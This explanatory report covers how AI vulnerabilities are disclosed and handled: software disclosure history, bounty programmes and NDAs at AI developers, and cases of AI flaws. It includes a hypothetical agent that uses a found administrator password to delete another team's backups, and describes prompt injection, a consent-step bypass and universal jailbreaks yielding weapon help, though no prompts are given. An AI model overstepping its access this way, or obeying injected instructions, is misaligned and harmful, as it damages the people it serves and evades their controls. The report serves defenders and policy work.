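# Responding to newly discovered AI vulnerabilities: disclosure, response teams and regular reviews

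## Vulnerabilities, disclosure and response teams in ordinary software

A vulnerability in an AI system is a weakness that someone can use to make the system do what its developer meant to prevent. A user might get a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen, or a stranger might hide instructions in a web page that make an AI assistant reading it send out the user's files. Whoever finds such a weakness has to decide whom to tell. The developer then has to determine whether the report is true, how much damage the weakness could do, how to fix it, and which other companies probably have the same problem.

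AI developers took most of their procedure for handling newly discovered vulnerabilities from software security, where researchers and companies have argued for more than three decades over who should tell whom about a flaw, and how soon. Parts of that procedure fit AI models badly, and seeing which ones requires some knowledge of how it works in ordinary software.

### The basic terms

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is a common reference for the vocabulary of vulnerability disclosure. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. The guide defines a vulnerability as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a system's security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause can be a programmer's mistake, a bad setting, or an unexpected interaction between two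 systems.

An exploit is software that takes advantage of a vulnerability, sometimes only to prove that the vulnerability exists. A patch is an update that repairs the product. An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised action occurred. It need not involve a vulnerability, since an intruder may log in with a stolen password.

CERT/CC also distinguishes a product from its instances. Windows 11 is a product, and the copy running on a particular server is an instance. After Microsoft publishes a patch, that server stays vulnerable until somebody installs the patch.

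### One bug, from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher testing a popular photo viewer finds that a malformed image file crashes it. After a few days' work, she can use the crash to run any command she chooses, so an attacker could take control of the computer of anyone who opens the image. CERT/CC describes what should ideally happen next.

She writes privately to the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product. Her report describes the flaw and usually includes a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that demonstrates it. The vendor's staff check the report and write back. Two to three business days is a reasonable time for that first reply, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), written with the US National Security Agency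 and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. CISA also recommends keeping these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally leak them.

The next step is triage, which means confirming the report, judging the bug's severity and deciding what to handle first. The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed list of questions (can an attacker reach the flaw over a network? does the victim have to open something?) into a number from 0 to 10. Severity is not quite the same as priority. CISA wants CVSS details in a flaw's public record, but it points vendors to a separate decision aid for choosing what to fix first.

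The vendor then tells the researcher how it plans to fix the bug and by when, and she agrees to publish on the day the fix comes out. Until then the finding is under embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as an informal agreement with a definite end date, a few days to a few months away. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, it lets anyone leave, and the only penalty is that others may not want to work with them next time. Embargoes fail more often the longer they last and the more people they include. When an embargoed finding leaks, Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of the Linux operating system, publishes immediately so that its customers at least know about the risk.

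Meanwhile the programmers write the patch, and the researcher may test it before release, which is worth doing. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for bugs in Google's and other companies' software, has several times received a first patch that was incomplete or created a new vulnerability. CISA asks vendors to also search their code for similar mistakes when they fix a bug.

The vendor and the researcher each draft an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and the remedy, and show each other their drafts. One of them obtains a CVE number for the flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier, such as CVE-2020-1027, so that vendors, journalists and network administrators can tell when they are discussing the same bug. Many large vendors may issue these numbers for their own products.

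On the agreed date the vendor releases the patch and both sides publish. Companies that build the viewer into their own products may have received the patch privately a little earlier. Deployers, the people and organisations that have to install the patch, then have reason to hurry, because attackers study a new patch to see what it changed. According to Project Zero, attackers quickly recover the full details of the flaw even when the vendor and researcher try to withhold them.

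### A compromise between silence and publication

In the early years of vulnerability disclosure, according to a short history by Aspen Digital, some researchers published flaws immediately on mailing lists such as BugTraq, some vendors denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered the consequences. Companies often treated the researchers as attackers.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the case for two extremes, keeping a flaw secret and disclosing it fully. People who keep a flaw secret hope that no attacker will learn of it if nobody talks about it. Secrecy also spares the vendor bad press, but it is hard to know how well it works because there is no data on flaws that stay secret. A vendor can instead warn its customers privately, but that protects everyone only if the vendor can reach every customer, which is unrealistic for widely used or open-source software. Under full disclosure,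 the finder publishes everything, often with working exploit code and sometimes without warning the vendor. Users then learn what they are exposed to and can demand a repair, and other researchers can check the claim, but attackers get the same information.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw first, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. Researchers gave up immediate publication, their main way to pressure slow vendors, and often agreed to withhold exploit code as well. In return, vendors gave up the option of keeping flaws secret indefinitely. They also came under pressure to stop making silent fixes, which are left out of the release notes and which customers are far less likely to install. Users had little say in this arrangement, and during an embargo they keep running software that at least the researcher and the vendor know is vulnerable.

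The older name was "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC dropped it because vendors and finders used the word "responsible" against each other. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish a vulnerability without a patch, and finders thought it irresponsible for vendors to take so long to produce one.

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* reminds US government agencies that anyone who holds information about a vulnerability can publish it at any time. Vendors therefore have to make private reporting attractive, and one way is to remove the threat of a lawsuit. Testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and researchers who fear this may not report at all. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Under CISA's sample wording, the company treats such research as authorised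 and makes that authorisation known if a third party sues, though this does not stop the third party from suing. In return, researchers agree not to use malware, copy or delete data, or exploit the flaw more than is needed to confirm it.

Vendors can also pay people who report flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. CERT/CC's *Coordinator* treats a bounty programme as a sign of a mature vendor, but warns that bounties bring in reports without creating the "internal plumbing" to deal with them. Bounties can also discourage researchers from publishing. Many programmes work like non-disclosure agreements, and in some of them a researcher who publishes early loses the legal protection as well as the money. CISA advises vendors against programmes that forbid disclosure.

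### The 1988 worm and the teams that followed

The first organisation built to coordinate this kind of work was set up in response to an emergency. On 2 November 1988 researchers at Cornell University noticed an unknown program copying itself between their computers. By nine that evening it had reached a dozen more sites. By the next day the network was so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to a history in Communications of the ACM. The program, later named the Morris worm after the graduate student who wrote it, used four vulnerabilities and, according to Claims Journal (2015), hit about 6,000 computers.

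Nobody was responsible for responding to the worm, so for 72 hours William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, relayed fixes and questions between the universities analysing it. They then wrote a memo recommending a permanent team, staffed around the clock. On 14 November a DARPA deputy director ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and they agreed to set up the team in Pittsburgh, where it became CERT/CC. When DARPA (1988) announced the centre that December, it argued that networks and machines were too varied for any one organisation to have all the necessary expertise in house, so the centre would coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. The founders expected other teams to follow. Scherlis later said of a single team for everybody that "Nobody would trust that team sufficiently." In 1990 an umbrella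 body, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, began to connect the teams.

Response teams have since specialised. If a bank employee opens the poisoned picture in the photo viewer and an intruder gets into the bank's network, the bank calls its computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which handles attacks on the organisation it serves. The CSIRT must find and remove the intruder, but it cannot repair the viewer. That is the job of the vendor's product security incident response team (PSIRT), which receives outside reports about the company's products and gets the fix through the company's departments. A researcher who reports a bug to a large vendor is usually writing to its PSIRT.

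If the flaw is in a free image-reading component that forty other programs also use, forty vendors need to know. Some will not respond, and one that publishes early puts the others' customers at risk. A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA can pass information between the parties and settle on a common disclosure date. Coordinators also step in when vendor and researcher disagree about whether a flaw is real. The roles can overlap. Most companies that sell access to AI models are both vendor and deployer, because they run their software on their own servers.

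### The 90-day deadline

Coordinated disclosure leaves open how long the vendor gets to fix a flaw. For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, results that Project Zero calls not "particularly compelling." So the team set a deadline. Originally, it told the vendor at once and published the details after 90 days, or sooner if a fix came out. Google (2015) extended the rule to all its researchers and called it a middle-of-the-road choice. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys bug reports from researchers, allowed 120 days.

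The reasoning was that attackers put more effort into finding flaws than defenders do, so they often know about a flaw in an important product before defenders report it. If that is right, a long embargo mostly hides the flaw from users.

In February 2015 Project Zero adjusted the rule, adding 14 days' grace for vendors with a patch nearly ready. Since 2021 it has also waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, so that users have time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors seven days, plus three days' grace, to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

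Vendors mostly meet the deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws subject to it. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The other 60 became public without a patch. Google has extended a deadline only ten times. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which took 216 days.

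These are Google's own figures, and they have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over reports without deadlines, so part of the gain may not reflect faster work overall. Still, one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates, which is hard to explain by prioritization alone.

One objection to publishing an unpatched flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero answers that its reports typically cover only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and that anyone skilled enough to do the rest could have managed without the report. That seems a fair defence for the bugs this team finds, but it is weaker for any flaw that a novice can exploit from the published description alone. The 90-day deadline was Google's estimate of what suited the industry in 2015,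 and it is now in dispute because AI systems can find and exploit bugs quickly.

### The same practice, applied to AI

The model at the core of an AI product is a very large collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the system gives useful answers. Programmers don't write these numbers by hand, so when a model behaves badly, there is no faulty line of code for a PSIRT to correct. Developers add safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. They may train the model to refuse, and may also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

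A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the attacker is normally the user. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them, normally against its user's interest.

A jailbreak is often just text that anyone can paste, so attackers need none of the further engineering that Project Zero counts on to slow them down. Many finders also skip the private report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, describes a poor reporting culture in which people post many jailbreaks on social media, a practice known in software security as full disclosure.

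CERT/CC published a notice about machine-learning systems that sort inputs into categories and are trained by gradient descent, a standard method. An attacker can make any such system misclassify an input by altering the input in the right way. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify. The method's inventors had not deployed any systems, and another paper from them would not have fixed the ones in use. The companies that had deployed such systems were hard to identify. CERT/CC concluded that the usual assumption that a product's vendor is best placed to fix it may not hold for some AI problems.

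## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) applies CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability to machine learning unchanged, including the part that covers unwritten security policies. That part is harder to apply to chatbots than to ordinary software. A software vendor doesn't have to spell out that strangers may not run commands on a customer's computer, but people disagree about what a chatbot may tell its own user, and the developer may not have decided until it sees the answer.

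### Five cases

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a kit for building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as running programs or sending mail. One tool in the kit lets the model run code on the host computer once a person has agreed. In August 2026 an entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, described a way around this consent step. A crafted prompt could route the request to run code through a second tool, with a setting that turned the consent step off. Although the attack arrives as a prompt, the mistake is in ordinary code, and nobody would dispute that it is a vulnerability. Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5, and users then had to upgrade. This case may be typical. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which helps run the CVE numbering programme, record a working group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

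Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to assign. Suppose an assistant reads a user's email, and an attacker has hidden instructions in one message to forward her invoices to a stranger. The company that built the assistant can stop it from sending mail without her approval, and the company that trained the model can train it to ignore such instructions, though that training probably won't work every time. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, blamed the architecture. In this participant's view, a model processes every prompt identically, whether it comes from an administrator or a user, so only safeguards outside the model can help. Another participant thought it wrong-headed to make model developers responsible at all. These are individual opinions, and "only" is too strong if training lowers the attack's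 success rate. Whoever decides what the assistant may do can usually act fastest.

A user can jailbreak a chatbot without breaking into any system, for example by pasting in a paragraph that gets it to explain how to culture a pathogen. The developer meant to prevent this, so it is a vulnerability in the sense used here, although many companies classify it differently. A business that has built a product on the model can filter requests, but the model's developer has to do most of the repair. OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). This alone doesn't show that OpenAI dismisses them, because it generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers either, and it asks people to report safety issues through other channels.

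The fourth case is a dangerous capability that nobody had measured. A developer might test a model for help with biological weapons, find little, and release it without safeguards in that area. Months later, a biologist might discover that the model can solve laboratory problems the tests didn't cover. She bypassed no safeguard, but I would still count this as a vulnerability because the developer would have wanted to prevent it had it known. Longpre and colleagues avoid the question of what counts as a vulnerability by using "flaw" as their broadest term, which requires neither malice nor any harm so far. Only the developer can repeat the measurements and add the missing safeguard or withdraw the model.

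In real cases, a jailbreak can be difficult to separate from the capability behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, discuss Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model to which the US government cut off access days after launch. They attribute the decision to an alleged jailbreak in one place and to the model's hacking abilities in another. Both can be true, because a jailbreak is only as dangerous as what the model can do.

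Finally, suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space. The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to delete another team's backups, with no attacker involved. The exposed password is an ordinary vulnerability that the company can quickly remove. The agent's tendency to use whatever access it finds is a flaw in the model, which its developer has to train away. That flaw becomes a vulnerability once an outsider can exploit it, for instance by giving the agent a harmless-looking task on which it will predictably overreach. A researcher who noticed the tendency might struggle to find a bug bounty programme that accepts such reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google's programme for AI flaws excludes "alignment issues", a term for models pursuing something other than what their makers or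 users intended.

### Incidents, and flaws that AI finds

The deleted backups are an incident, because the harm has already happened. A jailbreak that a researcher finds and reports privately is a vulnerability without an incident. If someone else uses the jailbreak to get help with a weapon, the developer has both a vulnerability and an incident, and must find out what that person obtained as well as block the technique.

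Flaws in AI are also different from flaws found by AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a DARPA competition in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Those flaws were in ordinary programs, which programmers can patch as usual. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains why AI is especially good at finding memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The program crashes or sets off an automatic checker, so the model can easily test its own guess. A dangerous answer about chemistry doesn't cause a crash, so testers have to recognise the danger in some other way.

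The CVE programme recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission to issue CVE numbers for flaws that their models find in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. OpenAI can therefore give a number to a bug that its model finds in another organisation's program, but its own policy excludes jailbreaks of that model. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, which is often hard to supply for a flaw in a model.

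### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A language model's output involves chance, so the same prompt can fail many times and then work, whereas a malformed image that crashes a photo viewer will normally crash it again. In Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, staff of the company's reward programme describe trying to reproduce a reported problem without knowing whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem appears about once in a hundred tries.

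If an attack works once in a hundred tries, and each try is independent, a staff member who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of never seeing it work (0.99 to the power of 20). An attacker who automates 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A report of a flaw in a model is therefore hard to judge if it leaves out the success rate. The conditions also matter, and *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends recording the model version, the prompt, and the state of any tools, memory and retrieved documents. Google adds that closely related models can respond differently, and that a problem may disappear and return as training changes. A repair may also lower the success rate without bringing it to zero, so somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable.

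Reports can still be useful. In its first year of paying for reports of flaws in generative AI, Google received over 140, and about one in six led to a mitigation, similar to the rate in its wider reward programme. Google excluded jailbreaks from the start, so this rate is weak evidence about jailbreak reports.

A second difference is that the cause lies in the model's learned weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary software, a programmer who finds the faulty code knows what to change, can tell whether two reports describe the same bug, and has an idea of what mistake to look for elsewhere. Two jailbreaks, one that asks the model to play a character and another that hides the request in a translation exercise, may exploit the same weakness or different ones, and there is no faulty line of code to check. The developer has to retrain the model or put a filter around it, then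 test whether the change worked and what else it affected. Weaknesses are also harder to classify. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that AI has no widely accepted standard for categorising them, and that existing attempts are incomplete or inconsistent.

The same attack technique can work on several companies' models. Software vendors that use the same faulty image component can all install the same corrected version, but companies that train their own models have no common component to replace, so each must test and repair its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The other two evidently did better, so a success against one model is a reason to test the others but doesn't show that they are vulnerable.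 In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend coordination centres like those in software security, partly because AI failures may transfer between systems. They also admit that security practice may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. If someone later finds a jailbreak, the developer can release a better version but cannot recall the copies. People who want help that the new version refuses to give have a reason to keep the old one. Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use for years, but the person running one is usually the potential victim and so has a reason to update. The same is true of prompt injection, which puts the person running the model at risk.

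### What 264 companies accept

The best evidence on how companies decide what counts as an AI vulnerability comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They identified 264 companies from lists of AI products in nine categories by Gartner, a market research firm. The companies ranged from model developers to makers of chatbots and data tools. The researchers searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the web for a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. They then analysed the policies that mentioned AI flaws, and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely.

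In a review of 264 companies, 64% had some reporting channel, in a few cases just an email address. Only 18% named AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among companies that develop general-purpose generative models, the share was 48%.

The 48 policies that mentioned AI were fairly consistent about flaws that have an equivalent in ordinary security, but they differed on whether to cover problems with a model's output. The counts below, from Piao and colleagues, show how often the policies declared each type in or out of scope.

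| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and for any given type, most policies that mentioned AI did not address it. Still, a company that would pay for a database bug that leaks customer records will usually pay for a prompt that leaks them too. Among companies that gave reasons for excluding something, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five cited poor reproducibility.

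Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. They called 46 proactive because these companies explain how to report AI flaws or provide a separate address for them. This group includes Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, which the researchers listed among the companies with a separate, unpaid channel. Another 115 were silent, meaning that they accept reports but their policies don't mention AI. The remaining 103 were labelled "restrictive", though only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports. The researchers found no reporting channel of any kind for the other 96.

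A company may fix AI vulnerabilities even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has no AI terms in its policy but has patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code. A researcher couldn't have known from the policy that Cursor would fix it.

Policies also lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Piao and colleagues caution that companies may have handled such flaws earlier under general rules or through internal testing, so the written policies may make the delay look longer than it was.

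They also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and news outlets are more likely to cover an embarrassing chatbot answer than a quiet data theft, so the true gap is probably smaller, though I doubt it disappears.

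### Do jailbreaks belong in bug programmes?

Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that are invisible to victims and change their accounts, but it excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. About a year later, Google explained this exclusion in more detail than most, giving three reasons. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, which makes the damage hard to assess. Second, duplicate reports are hard to recognise, which matters because the programme pays only the first person to report a bug. Third, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so mitigating them all could be infeasible.

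In October 2025, Google announced a separate reward programme for AI in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, it covers attacks that alter a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without approval or steal a model's parameters. Jailbreaks are still excluded. Infosecurity Magazine lists prompt injections as excluded too, though one that altered a victim's account would presumably qualify because of its result. Google's stated reason this time, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, was that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI has similarly argued that model safety issues are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly.

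This argument has some merit. A bug programme works well when a report leads to a specific repair, and a company that pays for every rewording of the same trick will use up its budget without making the model much safer. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to refuse to correct the grammar of abusive letters. On that view, people expect AI to do more to prevent harm than they expected of earlier software, and much of what they report as a vulnerability is a complaint about content.

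The comparison works for a rude poem but much less well for instructions on making a chemical weapon, which an attacker gets in their own session but can use to harm other people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Google itself acknowledges that jailbreaks have real, negative effects. So I don't think the "own session" argument justifies excluding dangerous jailbreaks, although it does explain why a team used to counting affected accounts finds them awkward to rate.

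Individual jailbreak reports still have value even if there will always be more jailbreaks to find. Software vendors also expect to keep finding bugs, so they rank them by severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* likewise argues that a problem nobody will fully solve needs a common measure of severity. A company can also limit which jailbreaks it pays for. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument that such flaws are unsuited to bounties.

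Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer Google's point about long-term work by arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, a claim that rests on experiments with rapid repair. Both have a stake in wider acceptance of reports, since Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. But if the claim holds up outside the laboratory, it answers most of Google's objection. A filter that catches one class of attacks doesn't change the model, and making the model itself resistant may well take years. But vendors of ordinary software also ship partial fixes while they work on better ones, and they still accept the reports. The reply is weak for hallucinations, where there may be no attack to recognise.

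In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a disclosure process for machine learning that is separate from existing programmes, because they think its problems extend beyond security. This would spare bug bounty staff from judging content, but someone would still have to decide which process should handle each report. For example, a prompt injection that makes an assistant insult its user could plausibly go to either.

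I find Google's difficulty with duplicates the most persuasive objection, because paying only the first person to report a jailbreak makes little sense if nobody can say whether two jailbreaks are the same. But this is an objection to paying for each report, and a company could receive reports without doing that. Google said it would offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to identify duplicates.

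## How outsiders report a weakness to a developer

A company can accept jailbreak reports without paying for each one, but people who find jailbreaks still need to know where to send them. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets several companies' chatbots to answer detailed questions about producing a dangerous pathogen. She wants the developers to fix it and would like to write about it publicly afterwards. As of late 2026, whether she can do both depends on which company made the model and what kind of harm she demonstrates.

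### OpenAI and Anthropic

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI safety flaws, such as prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. The programme excludes jailbreaks, so it is the wrong place for her report. OpenAI allows exceptions, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

She could instead apply to the private Bio Bounty Program. OpenAI used to run such bounties as short campaigns, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications for only three weeks. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set a narrow task, which was to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of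 OpenAI's biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) works in much the same way. The company pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers. Only people it has accepted can see the test questions, and they get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers.

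Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the latest terms cover only biology. OpenAI's 2025 questions included chemistry. A jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons does not seem to qualify for either bounty now.

If neither company accepts her, she can still email Anthropic. The terms of Anthropic's public bug bounty, dated May 2026, exclude jailbreaks but give an address for reporting them. Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address for the same purpose. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report.

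Anthropic also has a programme for cyber jailbreaks, which get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking. The table compares the routes for reporting a jailbreak. A dash means the company's bounty excludes jailbreaks. The terms for the cyber programme and the last three rows are as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August.

| Route and date | Who may report | Jailbreaks accepted | NDA | Top reward | Publication |
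|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Accepted applicants | Universal, biology | Yes | $50,000 | Only with consent |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Accepted applicants | Universal, biology | Yes | $35,000 | Only with consent |
| Anthropic, cyber programme (August 2026) | Anyone | Hacking help from Fable 5 | No | None | After agreeing on timing |
| Anthropic, email (May 2026) | Anyone | Any | None mentioned | None mentioned | Unclear |
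| Google (August 2026) | – | None; in-app feedback instead | – | – | – |
| Meta (August 2026) | – | None | – | – | – |
| xAI (August 2026) | – | None; email address instead | – | – | – |

Microsoft also runs a bounty for AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues mention it without saying how it treats jailbreaks.

### Google and xAI

Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its reward programme, according to Longpre and colleagues. It directs reports about harmful content to other channels, which for a jailbreak means the feedback buttons in the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google sends no acknowledgement and offers no way to track the report. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither the buttons nor the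 form has a place to explain how the user got the answer, which a developer would need to know to block the method.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes "model issues" from its bounty and gives an email address for them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else.

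One unanswered email doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general, and the company may have fixed the problem without telling him. But Barton-Cooper had no way to know, so he had to guess whether his silence was still protecting anyone. An address like this one would be enough for Piao and colleagues to count a company among the 64% with a reporting channel.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Their evidence that developers worry about liability is that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill that would have limited it, then retreated after public criticism. But nothing they cite connects this worry to the unanswered report, and having too few staff to answer the inbox would produce the same result.

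Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the large developers before release, so he can usually reach the right people. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set the repair timetable themselves, and never guarantee that they will act.

### Closed for biology, open for hacking

One of Anthropic's two programmes for jailbreaks covers biology. Its participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed, or anything about the test questions, the classifiers or the models. But Anthropic may keep and publish whatever they submit.

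When Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service, it announced the cyber programme and listed what the model's cyber classifiers should block. The list includes ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should also block exploit development and penetration testing, which security professionals do every day, until Anthropic has a better way to limit them to people it can trust. Anyone may report a way past these blocks, but reporters aren't paid. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, reporters sign no NDA, may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies.

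Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the US government cut off access to Fable 5, Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process for handling cyber jailbreaks, and nobody had applied similar pressure over biology. The timing fits, but another explanation is also plausible. A researcher can demonstrate a cyber jailbreak harmlessly, for example by having the model exploit an old bug that everyone has patched, whereas proof of a biological jailbreak may consist of the dangerous instructions themselves. Security researchers also expect to publish, and many would probably have ignored a programme that forbade it. These reasons could explain strict handling of biological material, but they don't obviously explain a ban on discussing a jailbreak that no longer works.

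The split gives the researcher with the universal jailbreak an odd choice, since her technique may well work for hacking too. If she demonstrates it on a cyber task and reports it through the open programme, she can eventually publish. If she enters the biological programme first, she could earn $35,000 but would need permission to mention the technique anywhere else.

She may also be unsure whether she can warn OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this legally ambiguous under both companies' NDAs. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages researchers to report shared flaws to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports, but the policy doesn't cover adversarial testing of models.

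### How much secrecy is justified?

Developers have a strong case for keeping an unfixed jailbreak secret, since anyone who reads it can use it the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to permanent secrecy. They would prefer an embargo like those in ordinary software security, during which researchers could still warn other affected parties.

Permanent secrecy has drawbacks for developers as well. Some capable testers won't sign an NDA. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were largely critical, and one wrote that the work suited their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Others publish on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. If nobody may discuss fixed jailbreaks, outsiders can't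 tell how common they are or how quickly companies repair them.

A developer could argue that publishing a jailbreak remains risky even after the company has blocked it, because fixes are rarely complete. A small variation may still work, or the original may work on a competitor's model. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact prompts, but a weaker one for withholding the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company took six weeks to block it.

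Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or an agreed period has run out. It would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. This seems close to the right balance, although a skilled attacker will sometimes be able to reconstruct the method from a general description.

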